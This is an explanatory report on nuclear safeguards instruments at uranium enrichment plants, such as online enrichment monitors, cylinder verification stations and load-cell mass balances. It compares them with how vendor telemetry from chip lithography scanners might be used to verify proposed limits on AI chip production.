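# Inspectors' instruments at uranium enrichment plants compared with vendor data from chip lithography scanners

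## What is measured at an enrichment plant and what a lithography scanner records

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that an international body uses to check that states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. At uranium enrichment plants, inspectors gather some of their evidence with their own instruments and some from equipment owned by the company they are inspecting. Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit the production of advanced AI chips. The body verifying such a limit might use data from lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. No such agreement is in force, so everything here about safeguards on scanners is either a proposal or an analogy with the nuclear case.

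In both settings, the inspectorate is the body that verifies an agreement, the operator is the company that runs the inspected plant, and the vendor is the company that makes and services a machine inside it.

### Uranium, gas and cylinders

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. It is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.71 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a fission chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), from the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy. Above 20 percent, uranium is classed as highly enriched, and states use it in nuclear weapons, naval reactors and some research reactors.

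The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by about one percent. This requires uranium in a gas, so plants use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to vapour at about 56 °C. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium. A gas centrifuge is a hollow rotor that spins at high speed inside an evacuated casing. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and tubes draw off a slightly enriched stream and a slightly depleted one.

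A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. In an example from *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for inspectors (Whitaker, 2019), one machine splits natural uranium, which is 0.71 percent uranium-235, into a stream at 0.87 percent and another at 0.58 percent. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in parallel to form a stage, which increases volume, and connect stages in series to form a cascade, which multiplies the separation. Whitaker's example cascade has 11 stages and 7,896 centrifuges. Each day it takes in 463 kilograms of uranium as feed and separates it into 80 kilograms of product, enriched to 2.87 percent, and 383 kilograms of tails, the depleted remainder, at about 0.26 percent.

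The uranium arrives and leaves in cylinders. In *Enrichment Process*, the plant operator Urenco describes how staff connect a cylinder of solid UF6 to the feed system and heat it, how the gas passes through the cascades, and how the product and tails solidify in separate cooled cylinders. Urenco weighs these cylinders to meet its regulators' accounting requirements.

The two things inspectors need to know about such a plant are therefore how much uranium is moving through it and what fraction of that uranium is uranium-235, and neither is visible. Whitaker points out that all the centrifuges in a cascade are physically identical, and nobody can tell how enriched the gas inside one is by looking at it. An inspector who walks through a cascade hall can look for an unexpected pipe or valve, but has to measure the gas to find out what the plant is making.

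### What inspectors have to detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) independently verifies that states keep to their safeguards agreements. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own safeguards inspectorate within the European Commission.

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists three things that inspectors at an enrichment plant must detect in good time:

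- diversion of declared material, where someone removes natural, depleted or low-enriched UF6 from the flow that the operator has reported;
- undeclared production from undeclared feed, where the operator brings in cylinders that it never reported, enriches the contents to the plant's normal level and takes the product away;
- enrichment above the declared maximum, and the production of highly enriched uranium in particular.

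Highly enriched uranium is the most urgent of these concerns because a state could use it directly in a weapon. But the loss of ordinary reactor material matters more than its low enrichment suggests. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009) calculated in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* that going from 3.5 to 90 percent takes only about a third of the separative work (the effort of separating the isotopes) needed to reach 90 percent from natural uranium. A state that had secretly obtained low-enriched uranium could therefore enrich it to 90 percent in a much smaller plant, which would be easier to hide.

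Undeclared feed is hard to detect for a different reason. Neither the feed nor the product appears in the plant's books, so balanced books are weak evidence that none was used. Boyer and colleagues note that the inspection approach the IAEA adopted from a 1983 international study, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, explicitly covered diversion and high enrichment but not undeclared feed. The IAEA later moved to close this gap with random inspections and a "mailbox", to which the operator sends declarations that it cannot retract. Inspectors who arrive without warning can then compare the plant with the operator's earlier declarations.

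### Why periodic visits stopped being enough

Under the traditional arrangement, inspectors verified the plant's whole inventory once a year, made interim inspections, usually monthly, and had the right to enter the cascade halls at short notice. Between visits, the operator stored newly received and newly filled cylinders so that inspectors could weigh and sample them. The IAEA wanted every cylinder to be available for checking and at least 20 percent of the flow to be checked, with the cylinders chosen at random.

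This becomes more burdensome at larger plants. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) calculates the measurement burden for three model plants. The table adds up the paper's figures for feed, product and tails cylinders to show how many measurements inspectors would need for a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sets it at 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235.

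| Plant capacity (tonnes of separative work a year) | Cylinders handled a year | Inspectors' measurements a year | Standard error of the uranium-235 balance (significant quantities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 274 | 72 | 0.18 |
| 3,000 | 1,644 | 429 | 1.1 |
| 9,000 | 4,932 | 1,284 | 3.2 |

The last column is the more troubling one, since extra staff would not fix it. The IAEA expects an operator's material balance to carry an error of about 0.2 percent. The smallest model plant takes in 6,566 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, and 0.2 percent of that is 13 kilograms, well below a significant quantity. The largest takes in 118,187 kilograms, and the same percentage comes to 236 kilograms. An entirely honest set of accounts could be out by three significant quantities. It gets worse when one asks at what point the discrepancy would raise an alarm. Boyer and colleagues put the IAEA's threshold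 at three standard errors, where a diversion has a 50 percent chance of detection, and for the largest plant that would be over nine significant quantities. (This concerns the annual balance taken alone. Inspectors also check individual cylinders.)

Unannounced visits can also miss the production of highly enriched uranium, because they catch it only if it is still under way when an inspector arrives. Boyer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that such visits would work only where a plant needed some 20 to 30 days to make one significant quantity, and they expected only small plants to take that long. For large plants they recommended unattended instruments, which measure and record continuously with no inspector present.

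The French plant Georges Besse II is one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world. At first it had monthly inspections, and its operator, Orano, had to keep cylinders waiting for them. Since November 2020 the IAEA has instead used data that a server collects continuously from the plant's weighing systems and mass spectrometers (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021, *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*). The IAEA's inspection effort, in person-days, fell by 60 percent.

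That figure should be treated with some caution because the people reporting it work for the organisations that built and use the system, and the approach had been running for less than a year. Euratom also kept its own effort at the old level. Its inspectors maintain the equipment and carry out physical checks that the IAEA relies on. Unannounced inspections continue, partly to confirm that the data collected in the inspectors' absence are genuine. So continuous data replaced the scheduled monthly visits but not the inspectors. The IAEA likewise expected its own online enrichment monitor, which measures the uranium-235 share of gas flowing through a pipe, to reduce sampling but not end it.

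### What a scanner does to a wafer

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The chip maker coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and the scanner projects light onto it in a pattern set by a mask, or reticle. Developing the resist leaves the pattern on the wafer, and later steps such as etching turn it into physical structures. The factory, or fab, repeats this cycle for each layer, so a wafer passes under a scanner many times before its chips are finished.

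Scanners differ mainly in the light they use. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser hits droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits this light. Extremely precise mirrors then direct it. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older generation, use longer wavelengths and print coarser patterns in a single exposure. Chip makers can partly make up for this by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures with different patterns.

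According to *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made seven-nanometre-class chips with DUV machines, at higher cost and with a greater risk of defects. Gilli and colleagues see no current alternative to EUV machines for chips at five nanometres and below, which include the most advanced AI accelerators. Leading-edge AI chips therefore depend on EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Less advanced AI chips can be made without them, and EUV machines also print smartphone chips, so knowing that a scanner is running is not enough to tell whether it is making AI chips.

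A scanner must hold tolerances that are often smaller than an atom for months on end. Its sensors detect tiny variations inside the machine, and other systems correct them. The resulting status and performance data are collected for production, to help keep the machine accurate and show when something is about to fail. Scanner telemetry is the part of these data that the machine sends to its vendor.

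Scanner data differ in kind from a weight or an enrichment reading. Uranium is conserved, so whatever enters a plant must come out or still be inside, and inspectors can check one measurement against another. No conservation law ties exposures to wafer output, and multi-patterning alone means that two fabs could make the same number of wafers with quite different numbers of exposures.

### The parties around the machine

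Two parties usually deal directly with the instruments at an enrichment plant, the inspectorate and the operator. The inspectorate is checking the compliance of the host state, which therefore also has an interest in the measurements. So does the company that supplied the centrifuges. At Georges Besse II the technology comes from the Enrichment Technology Company, and Vial and colleagues describe how the need to protect it limited how often the inspectorates receive weighing data. But the inspectorates do not depend on this supplier to produce the data.

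A scanner involves a third party, the vendor, as well as the operator and the inspector. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, Gilli and colleagues report, and EUV machines need a steady supply of its spare parts, software updates and hands-on service. A future inspectorate would struggle to match that knowledge of the machines, which makes the vendor an attractive source of evidence. But the vendor is not neutral, because the chip maker is its customer and it has designs to protect and sales to lose. The chip maker would want to keep its output and manufacturing methods private, and the host state might resist sharing data that showed foreigners how much its industry can make.

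The vendor's home state, which for ASML is the Netherlands, is also involved. Its laws bind the company, and it can restrict what the company exports. Other governments may get involved too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and by late July no supporting evidence was public. If vendor records were used to settle a dispute like that, they would come from a company with a direct stake in the answer. With a Chinese vendor, the home state and the host state could be the same, though Gilli and colleagues judge that Chinese machines are still at the development stage.

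Five questions make it possible to compare an inspector's instrument with a vendor's data feed:

1. Is the measurement independent, in that the inspectorate can make and interpret it without trusting the party under inspection?
2. Is it complete, covering all the relevant activity with no record missing?
3. Is it authentic, coming from an approved and unaltered instrument, with no change to the data afterwards?
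4. Who has custody of the stored data, and can anyone else alter or delete them?
5. Can a state or a company withdraw the inspectorate's access?

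## Independent measurement with the online enrichment monitor

Inspectors can own a detector and keep it locked up, yet be unable to convert its counts into an enrichment until somebody supplies a gas pressure. Their interpretation of a measurement can therefore be much less independent than the measurement itself. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of the online enrichment monitor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and uses "independently" to mean "with a minimum of information from the facility operator". The OLEM still needs some information from the operator, so it matters what that information is and how wrong the results could be if the operator lied.

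### From gamma rays to an enrichment figure

The OLEM sits on a header pipe, which carries the combined gas of several cascades. The gas is at a few Torr before the header pump and about 40 Torr after it (atmospheric pressure is 760 Torr). The OLEM is installed after the pump, where the denser gas gives a stronger signal and operators have fewer trade secrets to protect. This position is also outside the cascade halls, which makes the equipment easier to reach, as the IAEA's Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016) note in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*.

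Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays as it decays, many of them with an energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A sodium iodide detector outside the pipe records a spectrum of gamma-ray energies, typically every ten minutes, and software counts the rays in a band around 186 keV. Besides gamma rays from the gas in the pipe, the count includes the same gamma rays from solid uranium that has built up on the inside of the pipe, as well as radiation from nearby cylinders.

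The OLEM uses changes in pressure to separate the gas signal from this background. The gas signal varies with the density of the gas, while the signal from the deposits stays constant. The pressure in a header pipe changes when staff connect or remove cylinders, so over several hours the software can plot the count rate against the gas density and fit a straight line. The count rate on this line at zero density is the background, since no gas is present at that point. The slope of the line is proportional to the enrichment.

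The density comes from the pressure and temperature of the gas. Temperature sensors on the outside of the pipe are good enough for this, but the pressure has to come from a gauge. The enrichment is then

ε = K (R − B) / ρ

where ε is the enrichment in percent, R is the count rate in the chosen energy band, B is the background count rate, ρ is the density of the UF6, and K is a constant for that type of pipe and detector. For a 1.5-inch stainless steel pipe and a wide energy band, March-Leuba and colleagues measured K as 0.211, with count rates in counts per second and densities in kilograms per cubic metre.

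Here is an illustrative example, in which only K is a measured value. UF6 at 40 Torr and 25 °C has a density of about 0.757 kilograms per cubic metre. Suppose the detector records 34.4 counts per second, of which 20.0 are background:

ε = 0.211 × (34.4 − 20.0) / 0.757 = 4.0 percent

If the gauge reads 39 Torr when the true pressure is 40, the calculated density drops to 0.738 and the enrichment comes out at 4.1 percent. If it reads 41 Torr, the result is 3.9 percent. A pressure error of 2.5 percent therefore causes an enrichment error of about 2.5 percent in the opposite direction. An error of this size is realistic, since March-Leuba and colleagues put the uncertainty of their laboratory pressure readings at about 1 Torr. The same 1 Torr error would matter much more in gas at 10 Torr, where it would be 10 percent of the pressure. Temperature matters less, because an error of 1 °C changes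 the density by only about 0.3 percent.

This example assumes a fixed background. If the software instead finds the background by fitting a line, a gauge that reads one Torr low at every pressure does not affect the calculated enrichment, because the line shifts sideways and keeps its slope. A gauge that reads 2.5 percent low at every pressure changes the slope, but the points still lie on a line, so nothing in the data would reveal the error.

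The fit also requires the pressure to vary. Where it is steady, March-Leuba and colleagues propose calculating the background from a single reading, by rearranging the formula to B = R − ερ/K and using the declared enrichment for ε. The calibration then depends on the operator's declaration. If the operator declared gas at 5 percent to be at 4 percent, the software would attribute the extra counts to background, and the OLEM would continue to read 4 percent for as long as the pressure stayed the same. Inspectors could prevent this by calibrating against one of the samples that the IAEA planned to keep taking, since laboratory analysis is more precise than the OLEM.

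### Earlier monitors and the first installation

Well before the OLEM, engineers had built enrichment monitors that did not need a pressure reading. Strittmatter (1982) described one for the feed stream of an enrichment plant. Its results did not depend on the UF6 pressure and were accurate to better than 1 percent. However, Strittmatter quotes a result for gas at a favourable 700 Torr, more than 17 times the pressure in a centrifuge plant's header pipe.

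The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) was the IAEA's first unattended monitor for centrifuge plants. It checked the low-pressure pipe from an individual cascade and indicated only whether the cascade was producing highly enriched uranium.

The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) measured the enrichment itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1999) describes its use in Ohio, where the United States was blending surplus highly enriched uranium down to low-enriched uranium and had invited the IAEA to check. From December 1997 to October 1998, inspectors used the CHEM on two pipes, one carrying the highly enriched feed and the other the low-enriched product. A cooled germanium detector counted the gamma rays from uranium-235. A radioactive cobalt-57 source made all the uranium in the pipe fluoresce, and the same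 detector measured the resulting X-rays to determine total uranium. Dividing the uranium-235 measurement by the total uranium measurement gave the enrichment without using a pressure gauge.

In this respect the CHEM was more independent than the later OLEM. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues (2014) explain in *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* that the newer design drew on experience with both the CEMO and the CHEM to better suit unattended use. The OLEM has no radioactive source, which according to the IAEA makes it safe to maintain and able to work on its own. But without a source to make the uranium fluoresce, it needs another way to measure how much uranium is in the pipe, so the designers chose pressure and temperature. The OLEM can therefore run for long periods without an inspector, but it relies on a new input that might come from the operator.

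Oak Ridge and Los Alamos developed the OLEM with support from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They originally meant it for monitoring an agreement between the United States and Russia on blending down highly enriched uranium, according to *OLEM* (2016), a post by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. They passed the prototype to the IAEA, which turned it into field equipment. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, an Oak Ridge conference paper, estimates that a modern plant with eight process units might need 24 detectors to cover every feed, product and tails header.

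The IAEA first installed the monitor at Natanz in Iran, in January 2016. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, its 2015 deal with six powers and the European Union, Iran had agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. Checking this with samples could take three weeks or longer, mostly because they had to be shipped to Austria. The IAEA had already planned a monitor that gave results in real time, and it sped up the work because of the deal.

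It is harder to establish where OLEMs operate now. In 2016 the IAEA said that it would gradually install them in other countries, and Lebrun and colleagues reported that tests of prototypes were continuing in centrifuge plants. *Centrifuge Sentries* (Tyler, 2020), a Los Alamos magazine article, lists the OLEM among the instruments that IAEA inspectors use at such plants but doesn't name the plants. Natanz is also the only site that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) names, and Iran had the OLEM there removed in 2022. The IAEA may well have OLEMs running elsewhere, but there is little public evidence for any particular plant.

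### How accurate the OLEM is

The designers aimed for a relative uncertainty of 1 percent, or 0.04 percentage points for gas enriched to 4 percent. The software beat that target on simulated data. March-Leuba and colleagues generated artificial readings for gas enriched to 5 percent, with a known background added and a pressure that swung between 10 and 50 Torr. The two best counting methods gave averages of 5.00 or 5.01 percent, with a scatter of about 0.3 percent or less. Such large, regular pressure swings are ideal for the straight-line fit, and a working plant may not have them.

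In August 2014 the same team also tested with real gas, circulating UF6 through a test loop at five enrichments, from natural uranium at 0.71 percent to weapons-grade material at 93.7 percent. They calculated K from the gas at 4.62 percent and used the other four enrichments to check it. The uncertainty in K was between 1.3 and 2.6 percent, depending on how the software counted the gamma rays, and the team considered K consistent across the range.

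Their table of results leaves some room for doubt about that. For the 6 percent gas at the highest pressure tested, the published constants give an enrichment of 6.0 percent with the simplest counting method but only about 5.5 percent with the wide energy band. The gap is several times the stated uncertainty in K. It may reflect difficulty subtracting the background in that run, but it suggests that an OLEM's accuracy depends on analytical choices as well as on the detector.

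There is less evidence on performance in the field. *Final Report on the Viability of Acoustic Techniques* (Ramuhalli, Anheier and colleagues, 2019) puts the uncertainty in practice at "a few percent" over four or more hours, citing a private communication from J. Ely. James Ely led the IAEA team that evaluated the OLEM, so he was well placed to know, but readers cannot check the data. With an uncertainty of 3 percent, gas enriched to 4 percent would measure between about 3.9 and 4.1 percent. That is easily precise enough to detect highly enriched uranium, but much less adequate for combining the enrichment with cylinder weights to account for every kilogram of uranium-235.

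Deposits are a large part of the problem. Smith, Jarman and colleagues (2016) built a simulator that produces artificial gamma-ray, pressure and temperature data. Their paper, *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor*, identifies separating the gas from the background, including deposits, as the key measurement challenge. Ely told Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that the uncertainty grows as deposits accumulate, and that correcting for them takes extra work by expert analysts.

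One way around this is to use two detector arrangements at once. The 2018 Los Alamos paper *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* describes a prototype in which one detector receives its signal mostly from the gas and another mostly from the deposits. Ely's team has since built a successor to the OLEM, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor, on a similar principle. It has an array of cadmium-zinc-telluride detectors behind two kinds of collimator, shields that restrict where the gamma rays can come from. It weighs less than 30 pounds, about half as much as the OLEM. *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (Nuclear News, January 2026) reported that initial tests would take place over the following months at an IAEA centre in the United Kingdom.

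If the new sensor works, it should make the measurement more independent as well as more accurate. Inspectors could measure the deposits directly, even at steady pressure, and would no longer need a declared enrichment to work out the background. But they would still have to find out how much gas is in the pipe.

### The operator's pressure gauge

March-Leuba and colleagues describe two ways for the OLEM to obtain the pressure. The IAEA could install its own sensor, or it could attach a device to one of the operator's gauges to receive the signal. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that the design as of 2016 assumed a pressure signal shared with the operator. It adds that the IAEA wanted a way to measure the density independently, without intruding on the pipe.

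An ordinary pressure sensor has to be in contact with the gas, which means making an opening in the pipe. Ramuhalli and colleagues assume that plants will not allow new openings for inspectors' sensors, which probably explains much of the appeal of using a gauge that is already there. Arrangements may differ between plants. The IAEA describes the Natanz monitor as including pressure sensors, with all its components in sealed boxes.

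A dishonest operator could use a shared pressure gauge to make highly enriched gas look like low-enriched gas. Gas at 40 percent enrichment, well into the highly enriched range, contains as much uranium-235 per cubic metre at 4 Torr as gas at 4 percent does at 40 Torr, so the detector counts the same number of gamma rays. If the gas is at 40 percent and 4 Torr but the gauge reports ten times the true pressure, the OLEM will calculate an enrichment of 4 percent, even if every part the IAEA owns is working perfectly. The straight-line fit would not reveal the error if the gauge overstated the pressure by the same factor throughout.

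This deception would be difficult to sustain. With so little gas in the pipe, much less uranium would probably reach the cylinders than the operator had declared, and weighing them would reveal the shortfall. A sample of the gas would reveal the true enrichment. But the OLEM does neither of these checks, and its appeal is that it should reduce the need for visits and samples.

One remedy would be to add an X-ray source. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports on a different Los Alamos monitor at the Capenhurst plant in England, and concludes that this would remove the need to measure pressure. The CHEM takes the same approach with a radioactive source. The Capenhurst trial was going well, though the results sometimes jumped by about 2 percent, which the team suspected was due to errors in a clock.

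The other remedy researchers have pursued is ultrasound. A device on the outside of the pipe sends it through the wall and across the gas to a receiver. How much gets through depends on the density of the gas, because sound passes very poorly from metal into a thin gas. Industry already uses ultrasound to monitor gas flows, but *Acoustic Techniques for UF6 Density and Mass Flow Measurements* (2018) notes that pressures at centrifuge plants are roughly a hundred times lower than commercial instruments can handle. At such pressures, the signal through the gas is so weak that sound travelling around the pipe wall can drown it out.

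Ramuhalli and colleagues first found a usable signal in low-pressure air. They then tried sulphur hexafluoride as a stand-in for UF6, but it absorbed too much of the sound. In UF6 itself, they found a signal at pressures down to about 10 Torr and used machine learning to estimate the density from it. The uncertainty was 5 percent with about five minutes of measurements. They believed an hour of measurements would reduce it to about 1 percent, but did not have the resources to confirm this.

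These tests did not closely match plant conditions. The UF6 was stationary because a loop with realistic flow would have cost too much, and the only flowing gas tested was dry air. The researchers also left wall deposits for later study, although deposits could interfere with acoustic measurements as they do with gamma-ray measurements.

If the density is uncertain by 5 percent, the gas in the worked example could be anywhere from about 3.8 to 4.2 percent enriched. A measurement this coarse would be a poor replacement for an accurate pressure gauge, but it could still be a valuable check, because it would easily reveal a gauge that read ten times the true pressure. The IAEA could keep using the operator's pressure readings for precision and use its own coarser measurement to decide whether those readings are credible.

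### A station for whole cylinders

The gas ends up in cylinders, and US laboratories have developed an instrument to measure those too. The Unattended Cylinder Verification Station is a cradle fitted with radiation detectors, cameras and load cells that weigh the cylinder. Staff place a cylinder on it for a few minutes, and it measures the enrichment, the mass of uranium-235 and the total mass without an inspector present. *Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2016) specifies that the IAEA would own and operate the stations. Any data the plant operator received would come from the IAEA.

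Smith and colleagues tested a prototype for eight months, starting in April 2015, at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. They compared two methods:

- The Hybrid Enrichment Verification Array (HEVA), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses sodium iodide detectors. They measure the 186 keV gamma rays of uranium-235 directly, and they pick up neutrons through the gamma rays that these produce in iron and in the detector itself.
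- The Passive Neutron Enrichment Meter (PNEM), from Los Alamos, counts neutrons with tubes of helium-3. Single neutrons come mainly from uranium-234, another isotope present in small amounts. Pairs of neutrons arriving together come from fission in uranium-235.

Neutrons pass through the whole cylinder, whereas the handheld detectors inspectors now use measure less than 1 percent of its contents. The team excluded readings disturbed by nearby cylinders, which left 229 typical cylinders to analyse. The table gives the relative standard deviation, in percent, of the differences between the measured and declared values. The enrichment figures combine each method's two signals and cover cylinders above 1.5 percent enrichment.

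| Quantity and method | All 229 cylinders | 66 from Urenco's Eunice plant | 50 from Urenco's Capenhurst plant | IAEA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, HEVA | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Enrichment, PNEM | 10.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Uranium-235 mass, HEVA | 7.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Uranium-235 mass, PNEM | 7.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The enrichment target is the one the IAEA sets for handheld germanium detectors, and the mass target is its preliminary requirement for the station. PNEM worked better for cylinders from Eunice, while HEVA worked better for cylinders from a mixture of plants. HEVA did badly on natural uranium, where its results for two of three cylinders differed from the declared value by more than 30 percent. The researchers recommended combining PNEM's neutron counting with HEVA's direct gamma-ray measurement, and the later prototype did so.

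The figures for single plants look impressive, but they depend on three things that came from operators. The first is the set of declarations the station's results were compared with. The table assumes these were true, which is reasonable in a trial at a cooperative factory. The second is the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235, which both methods need to convert a neutron count into a mass of uranium-235. The ratio varies between plants, which is why the results were worse for the mixed population. The third is the total mass of uranium. The station's own load cells failed for parts of the trial, so Smith and colleagues used the declared mass to calculate the combined enrichment figures. Even with working load cells, the inspectorate would have to subtract the declared weight of the empty cylinder.

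The station can partly check the assumed isotope ratio by comparing its two signals, and the software flags the cylinder if they differ enough. It flagged a cylinder from a gaseous diffusion plant, an older type of enrichment plant, for which PNEM's enrichment value was 15 percent off. Seven unusual cylinders are too few to show how reliable the warning would be, particularly against someone trying to avoid it.

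A comprehensive final trial in the United States was cancelled in 2020. *Longstanding Nuclear Safeguards Project Wraps up with a System Sendoff* (Brim, 2021) reported that, after nearly 13 years of work, the laboratory would ship the prototype to Vienna for further tests.

### Ownership and independence

Owning an instrument gives the inspectorate a say over who can open it, adjust it or switch it off, but the independence of a result depends on whose information goes into it. Ownership and independence are easy to confuse because an inspectorate usually buys its own equipment in the hope of getting independent results, and this partly works. The IAEA could own every OLEM detector in a plant and still get the wrong enrichment from a false pressure signal.

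The cylinder station's measurements are not all equally independent. Besides measuring what is in a cylinder, the station can record a "fingerprint" of the cylinder's radiation and compare it with a later scan. Inspectors can use this comparison to check whether the contents have changed without knowing the declared mass, the isotope ratio or the weight of the empty cylinder, because these cancel out. Smith and colleagues placed four cylinders on the prototype a total of 18 times, without taking particular care over their position, and PNEM's neutron count varied by less than 0.2 percent.

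Comparing two scans is also more sensitive than relying on one. In the team's computer model, PNEM could reliably detect the replacement of about 8 percent of a cylinder's contents with depleted uranium from a single scan. With an earlier scan for comparison, it appeared able to detect the replacement of less than about 0.5 percent. The researchers could not test this over days and weeks, because Westinghouse usually processed the cylinders soon after they arrived. A fingerprint also cannot show whether the operator declared the contents honestly. Checking that with the same station requires information from the operator, even though the station's owner and detectors are unchanged.

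## Checking completeness with load cells and a uranium balance

An enrichment monitor measures only the gas that flows past it, and a cylinder station measures only the cylinders that staff place on it. If an operator connects an undeclared cylinder, or draws off gas through a pipe that inspectors don't know about, both instruments can work perfectly and still miss it. The data would then be incomplete even though no record was missing. A missing hourly reading leaves an obvious gap, but activity that never produced a record doesn't, so inspectors have to infer it from its effect on something they do measure. They can do this at an enrichment plant because uranium is conserved.

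### From weights to flows

Operators already weigh cylinders during filling and draining to control the process. *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*, by Garner and Whitaker, describes a typical station, where the cylinder rests on four force sensors called load cells. A weighing indicator supplies the load cells with a voltage, converts their signal into a weight, and sends the weight to the operator's controller. Garner and Whitaker assume that the IAEA would copy the data from that controller.

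Each time staff load a full cylinder at a feed station, the weight there jumps from zero, then changes little for a few hours while they connect hoses and purge light gases. Once the cylinder starts feeding the cascades, its weight falls for about three and a half days. Staff then spend about four hours extracting the last of the uranium, let the cylinder cool, and take it away. At a product or tails station, the weight rises instead, over about five days for product and four for tails.

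The slope of this curve is the flow rate. Garner and Whitaker's reference plant has a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year. It takes in 9,258 tonnes of UF6 a year and produces 1,552 tonnes of product at 3 percent enrichment and 7,706 tonnes of tails at 0.25 percent. A feed cylinder there holds about 11.9 tonnes and empties at roughly 141 kilograms an hour. A product cylinder holds 2.2 tonnes and fills at about 18 kilograms an hour. Adding up the flows at the stations on a header pipe gives the flow through that pipe, and multiplying by 0.676 converts the mass of UF6 to the mass of uranium.

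*Using Process Load Cell Information for IAEA Safeguards at Enrichment Plants*, by researchers at Oak Ridge and the University of Glasgow, lists several ways to check an operator's declarations with load cell data. Inspectors could count cylinders, calculate a mass balance in near real time, or look at the ratios between feed, product and tails.

### The two balances

Let F, P and T be the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and let xF, xP and xT be the fractions of each that are uranium-235. If the amount inside the plant stays constant, then

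F = P + T

F·xF = P·xP + T·xT

The first equation balances all the uranium and the second balances uranium-235 alone. Combining them gives the product that a plant should make from a given amount of feed:

P = F (xF − xT) / (xP − xT)

Suppose a plant separates 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, into product at 4.5 percent and tails at 0.25 percent. The product weighs 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4.5 − 0.25), or about 108 kilograms, which leaves 892 kilograms of tails. The feed contains 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 4.88 go into the product and 2.23 into the tails.

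It is reasonable to assume that the inventory stays constant, because centrifuges hold very little gas. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, assume 10 grams of uranium in each centrifuge and another 10 grams in its piping. Their reference plant, which also has a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work, has 80,000 centrifuges and would therefore hold about 1.6 tonnes of uranium. Garner and Whitaker's plant takes in that much in a little over two hours, so an operator could not keep much undeclared uranium inside the cascades for long.

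Now suppose the operator secretly enriches another 100 kilograms of natural uranium, which yields about 11 kilograms of product and 89 of tails. The weights that the load cells record depend on where this uranium enters and leaves. The table's figures are in kilograms, and an imbalance is the recorded feed minus the recorded product and tails.

| Route of the undeclared uranium | Recorded feed | Recorded product | Recorded tails | Uranium imbalance | Uranium-235 imbalance |
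|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters unmonitored, leaves through monitored stations | 1,000 | 119 | 981 | −100 | −0.71 |
| Enters unmonitored, only the tails pass a monitored station | 1,000 | 108 | 981 | −89 | −0.22 |
| Enters and leaves through monitored stations | 1,100 | 119 | 981 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters and leaves unmonitored | 1,000 | 108 | 892 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the measured output contains more uranium than the measured feed, so there must be feed that the load cells did not weigh. In the third case, the balance closes, but the data would show more cylinders than the operator declared.

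The balance cannot detect the last case, because the operator has in effect run a second plant through the same centrifuges and kept all of its uranium away from the load cells. To rule that out, inspectors need to know that uranium can enter and leave only through the monitored stations. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2009 to combine monitoring with random inspections of the cascade halls and stations, and with checks of the plant against its declared design.

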